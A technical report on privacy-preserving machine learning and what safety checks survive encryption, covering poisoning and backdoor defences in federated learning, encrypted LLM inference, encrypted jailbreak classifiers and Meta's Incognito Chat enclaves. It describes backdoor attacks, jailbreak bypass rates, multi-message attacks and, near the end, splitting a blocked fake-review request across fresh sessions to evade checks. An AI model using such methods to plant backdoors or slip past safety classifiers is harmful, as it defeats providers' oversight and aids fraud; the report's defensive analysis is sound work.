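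Choosing B takes some care because a loose limit lets attackers through, a tight one slows training, and honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues have participants report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The server can compute the median because it sees the lengths, which reveal little about anyone's data. False reports do little damage as long as most participants are honest.

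The proofs are slow to produce and large to send. For an update of 262,000 numbers, a powerful machine needed about 155 seconds to produce one, and a weaker machine about 500. Each participant had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as for the bare update. A simpler version limits each number separately and needs 51 megabytes. In that version the server can also check a random sample of the numbers, which cuts the powerful machine's time to 9 seconds. The sampling relies on the assumption that a successful attack has to push at least 0.5 per cent of the numbers over the limit.

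*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) aims to check more than an update's size. Each participant splits its update and proof into pieces and gives one piece to every other participant. The others check the proof jointly, under the server's supervision, and no small group of them can reconstruct the update. If the proof fails, the server leaves that update out and finishes the round with the rest. The system works as long as fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious.

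The server can use any check that it can write as a fixed formula about one update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four. The first is the size limit, ‖Δ‖ < B. The second requires the update to lie close to a reference update v that the server computes from clean public data, so that ‖Δ − v‖ ≤ B. The other two compare the update's direction with that of either v or the previous round's combined update. In the experiments, the server used 10,000 clean images to set the thresholds. A developer who uses federated learning because the data are private may have no comparable dataset.

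None of these checks uses a median or Krum, which compare updates with each other. An earlier system, BREA, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. With 250 participants, it also took 18.5 times as long as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system.

Their own system is fast only for short updates. With 100 participants and 1,000 numbers per update, a round took 2.4 seconds. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, they had to compress each update to 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about 7 per cent. Each participant still transferred 132 megabytes per round.

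*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduced the extra communication to almost nothing. It commits to a whole update in 256 bits, however long the update is. One version, ACORN-detect, detects a bad update but then has to abandon the round, so one persistent attacker could keep stopping the training. The other, ACORN-robust, identifies the participants responsible and continues without them, but its privacy guarantee holds only if the server follows the protocol.

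The table gives their comparison for 1,000 participants and updates of about 262,000 numbers each, with up to 5 per cent of participants malicious. They extrapolated the figure for EIFFeL from smaller tests.

| Method | Data per participant | Can finish the round without bad updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readable updates | 705 KB | Yes |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1,030 KB | No |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | No |
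| EIFFeL | 240 GB | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | No |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | Yes |

The proofs still take a lot of computation. With ACORN-detect, a standard laptop took just under 80 seconds to prove that 250,000 numbers were within a limit. ACORN-robust also needs more rounds of messages as the number of participants grows, while *Armadillo*, a later system with similar guarantees, needs a fixed number.

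### A small update can still be malicious

A valid proof shows that an update is within the size limit, but not what the update is meant to do. If the limit is 5, an update of length 4 passes whether it comes from the Moroccan cook or from someone trying to put cinnamon in everything.

The value of a size limit therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a large update. Sun and colleagues found that size limits work well, while Wang and colleagues planted backdoors despite them. Lycklama and colleagues ran both kinds of attack and found that the results differed largely because the attacks had different targets.

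Without a limit on update size, a single attacker in one round could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 in a handwriting model or by 100 in a photograph classifier. A suitable limit stopped this every time. It also stopped most attackers who took part in every round if they targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s. Their success rate stayed below 10 per cent because honest participants kept sending updates that corrected the model.

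With rare inputs, however, an attacker who was present in every round could gradually teach the handwriting model to read European-style 7s, which have a bar through the stem, as 1s. The attack succeeded half the time after 75 rounds. Teaching the photograph classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds. Neither attack needed large updates. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and attacks on them began to work.

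Lycklama and colleagues argue that a tighter limit can't solve this without stopping the model from learning from unusual but honest data. They still recommend size limits, because an attacker in a large system would have to control more than 1 per cent of all devices to be present so consistently. This argument is persuasive for a phone keyboard, but much less so for ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because a single malicious hospital would be present as constantly as the attack requires.

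### Letting participants judge the result

A server can ask participants whether the combined model has got worse, rather than examining their updates. This requires no change to secure aggregation, because every participant already receives the combined model.

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server picks ten participants after each round and sends them the new model and a series of earlier models that had passed. Each participant tests the models on its own data and counts the errors for each class of image. If the errors for some class change much more than they did between earlier models, the participant votes to reject the new model. The server discards it if enough of the ten vote against it.

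The idea is that a backdoor has side effects. A model that has learned to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds may also misclassify a few more ordinary cars. None of the voters in the experiments had examples of the backdoor, so they could detect it only through its side effects. The attacker could test for side effects on its own data, but not on the voters' data.

Honest participants with little data sometimes misjudge a model, so the server can't simply follow the majority. For photographs, Andreina and colleagues recommend requiring between five and seven votes out of ten. With five votes and a comparison over 20 earlier steps, the participants caught every attack on the photograph classifier and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models. The same settings gave no errors on handwriting, but with only ten earlier steps, the participants missed every attack on the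 handwriting model.

A later test by Rieger and colleagues was less favourable. It used an attack designed to keep the poisoned model close to a normal one, and the backdoor worked 80 per cent of the time despite the voting. The researchers were presenting a competing defence, and their classifier had trained for less time than the one in Andreina and colleagues' main experiments. Still, the voting defence depends on an attack having side effects, so an attack with fewer of them is an obvious way round it.

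A rejection also discards the honest work from that round, and the server still doesn't know who caused the problem.

### Opening updates inside an enclave

Rieger and colleagues propose a defence that uses secure enclaves to make it possible to check individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Participants send their updates to an enclave on the server, which passes them to enclaves on other participants' machines. Each participant's enclave tests every updated model on that participant's data and reports which ones look poisoned.

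The enclaves check the model's internal activity as well as its answers. An attacker can train a poisoned model to answer ordinary questions normally, but the model still has to recognise the trigger, and Rieger and colleagues found that this changed its internal activity even on images without the trigger. The server then groups similar votes and discards the smaller group. This step assumes that most participants are honest.

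In experiments, the defence identified every poisoned model and flagged no honest participant in nearly every setting, even with 49 attackers among 100 participants. The exception was the first round of training from scratch, when the model was still random and the poison had no lasting effect. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds in an enclave, compared with 18 seconds on the same kind of processor without one. These results on small image classifiers are encouraging but not conclusive, because the defence's designers also chose the attacks.

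Rieger and colleagues focus mainly on organisations, because these can afford machines with enclaves. Google's published design for phones, called confidential federated computations, puts the enclaves on the server side. Phones encrypt what they send so that only enclaves running approved, publicly inspectable programs can decrypt it. The design is mainly meant to show users that Google's servers do only what Google has promised. But a program in such an enclave can read every contribution, so it could in principle also compute a median. Both approaches depend on enclave hardware keeping its contents secret, which it has sometimes failed to do.

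### Noise on the device can help an attacker

Differential privacy is another way to hide updates. If each phone adds enough random noise to its update before sending it, the server can receive individual updates without learning much about anyone. The server can then run a median or Krum on the noisy updates, but the noise also helps attackers.

Suppose an app asks a million people whether they put cinnamon in meat dishes, and none of them do. For privacy, each phone sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, p is about 0.525, so roughly 475,000 phones send a false "yes". The server knows p and can correct for this:

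estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Since 2p − 1 is about 0.05, the correction multiplies differences by about 20. If 1 per cent of participants are attackers whose phones always send "yes", the estimate rises from zero to about 10.5 per cent. At ε = 1, which gives weaker privacy, it would rise to only 1.6 per cent. In general, a share α of attackers can shift this estimate by α × p/(2p − 1), or about α/ε when ε is small.

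Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed that this weakness affects every protocol in which each person sends one randomised message, and that it gets worse as privacy gets stronger or the number of possible answers grows. The attackers gain their advantage by skipping the randomisation. If they only lied about their cooking and let their phones add noise as usual, attackers making up 1 per cent of respondents would shift the estimate by just one percentage point.

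### The trilemma

Training a model takes many messages and many examples per participant. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues analysed this more general case in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023). They assume that n participants with m examples each train a model with d parameters, and that up to f participants, fewer than half, are malicious. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about people's data, so each honest participant must make its messages differentially private, with privacy loss ε and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

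A further number, G, describes how much honest participants' data differ. Each participant's data would push the model in a certain direction, and the average squared distance between these directions and their mean is at most G². The error is the amount by which the trained model does worse on the honest participants' data than the best possible model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than

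d/(ε² n m²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε² m²) + (f/n) × G².

The term with d is the error that privacy adds when everyone is honest. The term with G² is the error that attackers add when there is no privacy, and it grows with the differences between honest participants because those differences make attackers harder to detect. The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy with protection against attackers. Halving ε makes the d term and the middle term four times as large.

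For large models, the extra error from combining privacy with robustness is small compared with the error from privacy alone. It is smaller by a factor of d/f, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of attackers, so with a million parameters and 100 attackers it is 10,000 times smaller. This requires a suitable aggregation rule, which Allouah and colleagues designed for the purpose. The guarantee is worse for the coordinate-wise median, because the extra error term grows with the number of parameters.

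The proof also covers only the simple task of estimating an average, and it requires ε to be at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))). For n = 100 participants with m = 1,000 examples each, that limit is about 0.007, which is far stricter privacy than in the cinnamon survey. Allouah and colleagues show that their method comes close to the limit for models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. The error is also an average over honest data, so a model with low error could still contain a backdoor that affects only rare inputs.

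In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) looked instead at generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They proved that the conflict disappears when privacy is strong, because more noise then makes the gap smaller. With weaker privacy, the conflict returns and more noise makes the gap larger. However, a small gap is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data.

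### When clipping and noise do help

The conflict in the trilemma arises because the participants don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite other research in which a trusted server adds the noise, and privacy and robustness reinforce each other.

Clipping and noise limit every participant's influence, including an attacker's. Clipping stops any participant from moving the total by more than B. The server then adds enough noise to make it hard to tell whether any one participant took part. If the whole training process is ε-differentially private with respect to each participant's entire contribution, then k attackers can raise the probability of any outcome, such as a working backdoor, by a factor of at most e^{kε}. At ε = 0.1, ten attackers can make a backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without them. With 100 attackers the factor is about 22,000, which is too weak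 a limit to be of much practical use.

Clipping and noise are most useful when there are few attackers, and the noise has to come from someone the attackers don't control. The server can add noise to the total without seeing any individual update, so this works with secure aggregation. Clipping still needs a cryptographic proof or an enclave to enforce it, because attackers could otherwise skip it.

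Noise may also help with the rare inputs that size limits fail to protect, because it makes unusual examples harder for a model to memorise. Lycklama and colleagues expect this benefit but warn that noise reduces accuracy and fairness.

### Language models and real use

The experiments on hidden updates used small models. The largest model Lycklama and colleagues tested was a text generator with 818,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used image classifiers, as did Rieger and colleagues. Recent work on poisoned fine-tuning has used models with seven billion parameters, more than 8,000 times as many as the Shakespeare model.

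The time needed to generate a proof grows roughly in proportion to the length of the update. At the speed Bell and colleagues report, a laptop would need about 26 days per round to generate a proof for all seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added parameters, perhaps ten million, and a proof for these would take a little under an hour. That might be acceptable for a hospital with a good server, but not for a phone.

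Voting on the combined model avoids proofs, but every voter would need copies of some twenty earlier models, which is a problem at this scale. The method also counts errors for each class of image, which has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes free text. Defences built for language models, such as Chen and colleagues' check for suspiciously similar updates, have so far required that the server can read the updates.

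Secure aggregation is used at large scale for predictive typing, as Bell and colleagues note, but the defences added to it have mostly remained research prototypes. Some researchers have proposed splitting the server's work between two organisations that promise not to collude, which would make the checks much more efficient. Lycklama and colleagues learned from companies that this is difficult to arrange, even when the second organisation is a non-profit. Enclaves have moved further towards practical use. Rieger and colleagues were adding their defence to OpenFL, a software framework for federated learning, and Google reported in 2025 that it had used its enclave design to find new words for the Gboard keyboard. That involves counting what people type, which is simpler than checking whether someone has poisoned a model.

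## What can a provider check when data stay encrypted throughout?

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, unlike enclaves, process data without decrypting them, so no machine at the provider ever holds a readable prompt. The provider can still run a safety classifier on the prompt, but its output is also encrypted, and somebody has to decide who may decrypt it.

### Adding 3 and 4 without seeing them

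Most recent systems that run language models under homomorphic encryption use a scheme called CKKS, as Park, Park and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. A toy version shows how it works. All numbers wrap round at 1,000, and the user picks a secret key, say 7. To encrypt a number m, the user's device picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = 10m + e − 7a.

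The encrypted number is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the device computes b + 7a, divides by 10 and rounds.

- To encrypt 3 with a = 52 and e = 1, the device computes 30 + 1 − 364 = −333, which wraps round to 667. It sends (52, 667).
- To encrypt 4 with a = 81 and e = 1, it computes 40 + 1 − 567 = −526, which wraps round to 474. It sends (81, 474).
- The server adds the pairs and gets (133, 141), because 667 + 474 = 1,141 wraps round to 141.
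- The device computes 141 + 7 × 133 = 1,072, which wraps round to 72. It divides by 10, gets 7.2, and rounds to 7.

The server has added 3 and 4 without learning either number or the sum. Without the errors, usually called noise, anyone who knew one of the encrypted numbers could find the key with school algebra. The real scheme replaces a and b with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients, and packs thousands of values into each ciphertext.

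### Why a language model is harder

The sum came out as 7.2 because adding the ciphertexts also added their noise. Multiplication increases the noise more. The noisy values inside the ciphertexts are 31 and 41, and their product, 1,271, represents 12.71, which rounds to 13 even though 3 × 4 is 12.

Real systems scale their numbers up by about a trillion instead of by ten, so the noise starts out negligible. But every multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's numerical range, and eventually the server can't multiply any further. In the set-up used in *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this happens after 17 multiplications in a row. The server then has to refresh the ciphertext without decrypting it, a compute-intensive step called bootstrapping. A language model needs a great many of these refreshes. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each one takes about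 19 milliseconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

CKKS can't directly compute the exponentials, divisions and square roots that a language model also uses, so the server has to replace each of them with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built Themis, an open-source system for running Llama 3 under encryption, explain that such a polynomial is accurate only over a chosen range, and that a wider range needs a higher degree. A few of a language model's internal values are far larger than the rest. The server can't see which ones, so it has to use a polynomial whose range covers every value. For one common function, Min and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 127, which takes at least seven of the 17 multiplications.

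Normally, most of a model's running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that under encryption, the small nonlinear functions between these multiplications take the most time.

Long prompts require more computation because a language model compares the tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words, with each other. A prompt of 128 tokens has about 16,000 pairs, and one of 4,096 tokens has nearly 17 million. Park and colleagues reduce the encrypted computation by encrypting only the last 128 tokens of a long prompt and processing the rest unencrypted. This suits a user who pastes in a public document and adds a confidential question. The provider could monitor the unencrypted part as usual, but a user with something to hide would presumably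 put it in the encrypted part.

### How long it takes

Encrypted inference has become much faster. The best published time for running BERT-Base, a small 2018 language model, on one A100 (an older data-centre GPU) fell from 602 seconds in 2025 to 24.6 seconds in You and colleagues' system. Larger models now run too. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reuse encrypted results from earlier tokens, so the server doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

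Secure multi-party computation avoids most of the heavy arithmetic but sends a lot of data between the parties. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up a version in which the user's device splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. If numbers wrap round at 100, the device might split 3 into 58 and 45, and 4 into 21 and 83. One server adds 58 and 21 to get 79, and the other adds 45 and 83 to get 28. Adding 79 and 28 gives 107, which wraps round to 7. The servers can add hidden numbers without contacting each other, but they have to communicate to multiply two of them. A single pass of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, over 128 tokens requires 0.8 gigabytes of traffic and 12 gigabytes of key material that the servers can use only once.

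The table gives recent published times. The first five rows use homomorphic encryption and the last two use multi-party computation.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Read 128 encrypted tokens | 22 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 GPU | Read 128 encrypted tokens | 366 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Write one token | Under 100 s |
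| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | Read 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | Write one token | 33 s |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 servers with 1 GPU each | One pass over 128 tokens | 1.1 s |
| Das and colleagues, on a system called PUMA | LLaMA-7B | 3 servers on a fast network | Write one token | 164 s |

These rows are not a ranking. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found 395 pairs tested on the same kind of task, but only one pair was tested under comparable assumptions. For example, some reported results exclude preparation time, and others are averaged over a batch of queries.

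At 33 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take almost two hours. If each of the eight GPUs rents for a dollar an hour, it would cost about $15.

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) estimates that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of roughly 10,000 and describes it as impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. The largest model that Das and colleagues found running under full cryptographic protection, in 2024, has 13 billion parameters, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would need between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds unencrypted. The two-minute method would also use up 1.4 terabytes of keys for each token. Private chat services use enclaves instead because enclaves can run large models today.

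### A verdict that the server can't read

A safety classifier is also a model, so a server that can run a chatbot on an encrypted prompt can run a classifier on it too. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The server gets this output encrypted under the user's key and can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, so it can't follow a rule such as "if the output is 0, refuse".

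Min and colleagues found a way to enforce the verdict without anyone at the provider reading it. The server prepares both the model's answer and a standard refusal, and combines them by arithmetic. If g is the encrypted verdict, the server computes

g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal.

The user decrypts the answer when g is 1, because the second term vanishes, and the refusal when g is 0. The server does the same calculation in both cases, and the provider never learns whether it sent the answer or the refusal.

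To compute g, the server must check whether the classifier's score is above a threshold, but CKKS can't compare numbers directly. The server approximates the comparison with another polynomial, so g may come out as 0.01 when it should be 0. The user's decrypted refusal would then contain a faint trace of the forbidden answer. To hide that trace while keeping permitted answers readable, the server adds random noise that is strong when g is near 0 and weakens as g approaches 1.

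The researchers tested three existing classifiers on the chatbot Llama-3-8B, using two H200 GPUs. Llama Guard is a separate eight-billion-parameter model that reads the prompt. JBShield checks the chatbot's internal activity for signs of a harmful request, and GradSafe examines how the chatbot's parameters would have to change for it to comply. The tests used 2,215 jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations meant to get round a model's refusals, and 1,805 harmless prompts. The averages in the table give equal weight to each of six kinds of jailbreak.

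| Classifier | Jailbreaks that got past it | Jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | 110 GiB |

The classifiers gave the same verdicts with and without encryption 99.7 per cent of the time. They added no delay, but mainly because the chatbot took so long to write its 200 tokens that the classifier always finished first. Packing the classifier and the chatbot into the same ciphertexts avoids the extra memory Llama Guard needs, but cuts the number of requests the server can handle at once from sixteen to eight.

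The weak results come from the classifiers themselves. JBShield stopped none of the harmful answers, because it blocked only jailbreaks that the chatbot refused anyway. All three classifiers let through at least 98.5 per cent of attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages. Classifiers also struggle with these attacks when the text is readable, but Min and colleagues note that an operator can then fall back on reading the conversation. The researchers didn't test classifiers that check the finished answer, because these would have made the user wait even longer.

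### If only the user can decrypt

Min and colleagues' system gives users the strongest privacy. The provider has no key, so users have to trust the encryption and their own software, but not the provider's intentions. The provider has to trust that the user's software follows the protocol. The analysis covers users who encrypt any prompt they like, but not users who tamper with the protocol.

This arrangement can block a request but can't report it to the provider. If a user receives forty refusals in an evening, the provider doesn't know, so it can't ban the account, compare it with others or notice that the next attempt succeeded. It also can't find out how often the classifier refuses harmless requests unless users complain.

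A provider could ask the user's device to decrypt the verdict and send it back, but a dishonest user would report "safe" whatever the verdict was. To rely on the report, the provider would need a cryptographic proof that the device had decrypted the verdict correctly, similar to the proofs about hidden updates in federated learning.

### If several parties decrypt together

The power to decrypt can also be divided. With secret shares, two servers can compute a verdict that neither can read alone. They can then combine their shares of the verdict to read it, and send their shares of the answer only to the user. Homomorphic encryption allows something similar if several organisations each hold part of the key.

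The provider would then learn which requests the classifier had flagged, and could count them or ban an account. But the servers that can jointly reveal the verdict can also reveal the prompt. Users have to trust that the organisations running them won't collude, and that no court or intruder will gain access to both. Ma and colleagues' security proof also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and that at most one tries to learn more than it should. Companies that considered this arrangement for federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that it is hard to find a suitable second organisation.

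Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make it harder to prevent abuse. They suggest access controls, limits on how many requests a user can make, and checks on outputs at points where the system deliberately reveals them. A provider can enforce the request limits without reading any content. Whether outputs can be checked depends on who receives them. An employer that runs a private assistant for its staff could check the answers as they arrive on its own system. If the answers go straight to a member of the public, there is no such point at which to check them.

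### If the provider learns one bit

The user's device and the server can also run a joint computation that gives the server only one bit, "flagged" or "not flagged". Disclosing even this one bit breaks end-to-end encryption in the strict sense that Knodel and colleagues use.

How much one bit reveals depends on the question. "Does this prompt ask for help with fraud?" and "Does this prompt criticise the government?" both have one-bit answers. If the server can ask different questions about the same message, twenty answers are enough to single out one possibility among a million. Users therefore have to trust that the classifier looks only for what the provider has announced and runs only once per message. They can't easily check this if the provider keeps the classifier secret, which it may want to do to stop attackers from testing ways to evade it.

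False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and Llama Guard does as well in everyday use as in Min and colleagues' tests. Out of a million prompts, it would flag about 61 of the 100 harmful ones and about 18,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 300 would be right. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read flagged conversations before acting on them, but with encrypted data a reviewer would have only the bit. The provider could wait to act until an account had collected many flags, or ask the user for the text, which an innocent user might reasonably refuse to share.

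Researchers noticed this gap in encrypted messaging before chatbots became common. *Outside Looking In* (2022) reviewed technical proposals for moderating encrypted services and found that they all dealt with detecting content, which is only one part of moderation.

### What already runs on phones

Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since iOS 18, released in 2024. One feature, Live Caller ID Lookup, lets a phone check an unknown caller's number against a company's database without revealing the number to the company. Another, Enhanced Visual Search, recognises landmarks in a user's photos using a database on Apple's servers.

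A simplified lookup shows why this is feasible. Suppose the database has three entries, 5, 8 and 2, and the phone requests the second by sending encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0. The server computes 5 × 0 + 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 and returns an encrypted 8, but it can't determine which entry it has sent. Each value goes through only one multiplication, so the noise stays small and the server doesn't need bootstrapping. It must include every entry in the calculation, because skipping one would reveal that the phone hadn't requested it. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the database.

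For landmarks, the phone does the difficult part. A model on the phone turns the relevant part of the photo into a short list of numbers, and the phone encrypts the list. The server multiplies the encrypted list with the lists for known landmarks and adds up the results to get similarity scores. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. A chatbot can't divide its work this way when the model is too large for the phone, because the server has to run every layer for every token, including the functions that CKKS handles badly.

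Encrypted lookups could support some narrow safety checks, such as warning a user that a link is on a list of known scams. But the result again goes to the user. The company that runs the caller database doesn't learn which users have received calls from fraudsters, and a chatbot provider that used the same method wouldn't learn who had pasted in a scam link.

### Poison in encrypted training data

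Several organisations can also use multi-party computation to train a model on their combined data. For instance, each hospital in a group could split its records into shares and send them to a few servers, which train the model without seeing any record. The servers train on whatever they receive, so if one hospital's records contain a backdoor, the model learns it.

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, proposed keeping the hospitals' contributions apart:

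1. Each hospital trains its own model on its own records.
2. It splits the model, along with a small set of test records, into shares for the servers.
3. The servers test every hidden model on everyone's hidden test records and discard those with low accuracy.
4. When a user sends a query, the remaining models vote on the answer, again without the servers seeing the models or the query.

A malicious hospital can then corrupt only its own model, which has one vote. If three of ten hospitals plant the same backdoor and the other seven models answer correctly, the correct answer wins by seven votes to three. The accuracy test contributes less to this protection, since a backdoored model can do well on ordinary records.

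The design is also more efficient, because the hospitals train on readable data in their own buildings, and only the testing and voting need encrypted computation. Chaudhari and colleagues report that training was 39 times faster than with an earlier four-party system and needed 36 times less communication. The design also made backdoor attacks substantially less successful.

Their guarantee depends on how often the honest models agree. In the example, if two of the seven honest models make the same mistake as the backdoored ones, the vote is tied at five each. Such mistakes are more likely when the hospitals have very different patients, since each model learns from only one hospital's records. A disease that every hospital sees twice a year might be easy to learn from the combined data but too rare for any single model to learn. Every query also runs through all the models, so each answer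 takes more computation as the group grows.

Voting suits a model that chooses between a few labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". Ten language models asked to summarise a patient's history would write ten different summaries, so there would be no majority. Voting also doesn't help against the attack that Zhao and colleagues studied, in which honest organisations download the same poisoned public dataset. If six of the ten hospitals had trained on it, the backdoored answer could win the vote.

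## Which safety checks still work inside a secure enclave?

Software inside a secure enclave works on readable text, so a provider can run the same safety classifiers there as on an ordinary server, without the long delays of homomorphic encryption. But the enclaves that Meta and Apple use for AI keep neither the conversation nor the classifier's results, so staff can't review those results in a log as they could on an ordinary server.

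The clearest example is Incognito Chat, a private mode for the Meta AI chatbot. Meta announced it on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and was still rolling it out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

### One request, step by step

Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations. They run on a system called Private Processing, which Meta first built to summarise unread WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. The fullest description of the system is Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

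Suppose a restaurant owner opens an Incognito Chat and asks for fifty fake customer reviews. The request goes through these steps:

1. The owner's phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta, which proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, currently Fastly, operates. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the encrypted request without the address.
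3. Meta's system picks an enclave, which sends the phone a remote attestation. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD processor and that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the prompt.
4. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key that Meta doesn't have.
5. The phone encrypts the prompt, together with the earlier messages in the chat, and sends it.
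6. A program in the enclave, called the orchestrator, decrypts the text and passes it to the language model and any classifiers, which run in other enclaves.
7. The orchestrator encrypts the reply and returns it to the phone.
8. The enclaves delete the text.

The relay matters most while Meta's system is choosing an enclave, because it stops anyone at Meta from steering a particular person's chats to a machine that has been tampered with. After that, some features send encrypted requests directly, so Meta may see the phone's IP address.

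Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call Meta's approach "operator-blind processing" because Meta still does the computing but has given up the ability to read the data it processes. The approach works only as long as the hardware and software are sound. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before launch found 28 problems, eight of them severe.

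### Checks that run beside the model

The first filter is still the model's own training, which works as well in an enclave as anywhere else because it depends only on the text of the conversation. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse, and eventually stop interacting with them (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). It might offer to draft a note for the restaurant owner asking real customers for reviews. Christakis and Swire note that when users bring up suicide or self-harm, chatbots generally point them to expert help rather than simply refusing.

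A provider can also run classifiers alongside the model. Meta has published little about the ones it uses. It says in its white paper that some models may classify their inputs, and the files it lists for the orchestrator include "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". Integrity is Meta's usual word for enforcing its content rules. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2 and two other tools, but they cite a Meta page about Llama 3. Incognito Chat launched with a newer model, Muse Spark, so the current classifiers may be different.

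*Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit by the security firm NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), describes an "Output Guard" in the older summary feature, a second language model that checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards. The guard has its own enclave and large GPU.

An enclave doesn't make a classifier more accurate. Christakis and Swire expect classifiers in enclaves to miss the same things as classifiers elsewhere, including ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, role-play that hides a real purpose, and harmful requests that a user builds up over many messages.

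### What Meta receives

If a classifier blocks a request for fake reviews, Meta doesn't see the prompt, the verdict or the refusal. Encryption alone wouldn't hide the verdict from someone watching the network inside the data centre, because an answer of "unsafe: fraud" is longer than "safe". According to the white paper, Meta designed the system so that the size of this traffic doesn't reveal which answer the classifier gave.

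Meta still receives some information from the enclaves, including numerical counters, figures such as processor load, and error messages that match a list of permitted patterns. It also monitors the host machines for signs of tampering, such as new processes or unexpected logins. In its 2025 post introducing the system, Meta calls this "abuse detection", but it means abuse of the servers. Its threat model covers insiders, suppliers, and users who attack other users, but not someone who wants the chatbot's help with a fraud, because that person isn't trying to steal anyone's messages.

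Web search is an exception to the secrecy. If the model needs recent information, it writes a search query, which leaves the enclave in plaintext and passes through Meta's servers to a search engine. Queries are limited to 100 characters each and five per prompt, and users can turn web search off. Meta can read the queries but doesn't link them to a user's identity. If the restaurant owner asked about recent fines for fake reviews, Meta might see a search for them but wouldn't know who had asked.

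Information moves more freely into the enclaves than out of them. Meta can load new models, thresholds and lists at any time, as long as it records each change in Cloudflare's log. It could make the fraud classifier stricter, for example, but it wouldn't learn from the enclaves whether the change had helped.

### Checks that need a memory

The orchestrator handles each request independently, so the phone has to resend the earlier messages each time for the model to follow the conversation. A classifier can therefore check the whole chat and might detect a harmful aim that the user has spread over several messages.

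It can check only the current session, however. According to TechRepublic, a session is over once the user closes the app or locks the phone, and the chatbot then loses the earlier messages. If the chatbot refuses to write fifty fake reviews, the restaurant owner can start a new session and ask for five sample reviews in different styles. Ten such chats would produce all fifty, and each would look like a small writing exercise. OpenAI's temporary chats also disappear from the user's history, but the company can keep readable copies for up to 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Christakis and Swire, whereas Meta has no copies of Incognito chats to compare.

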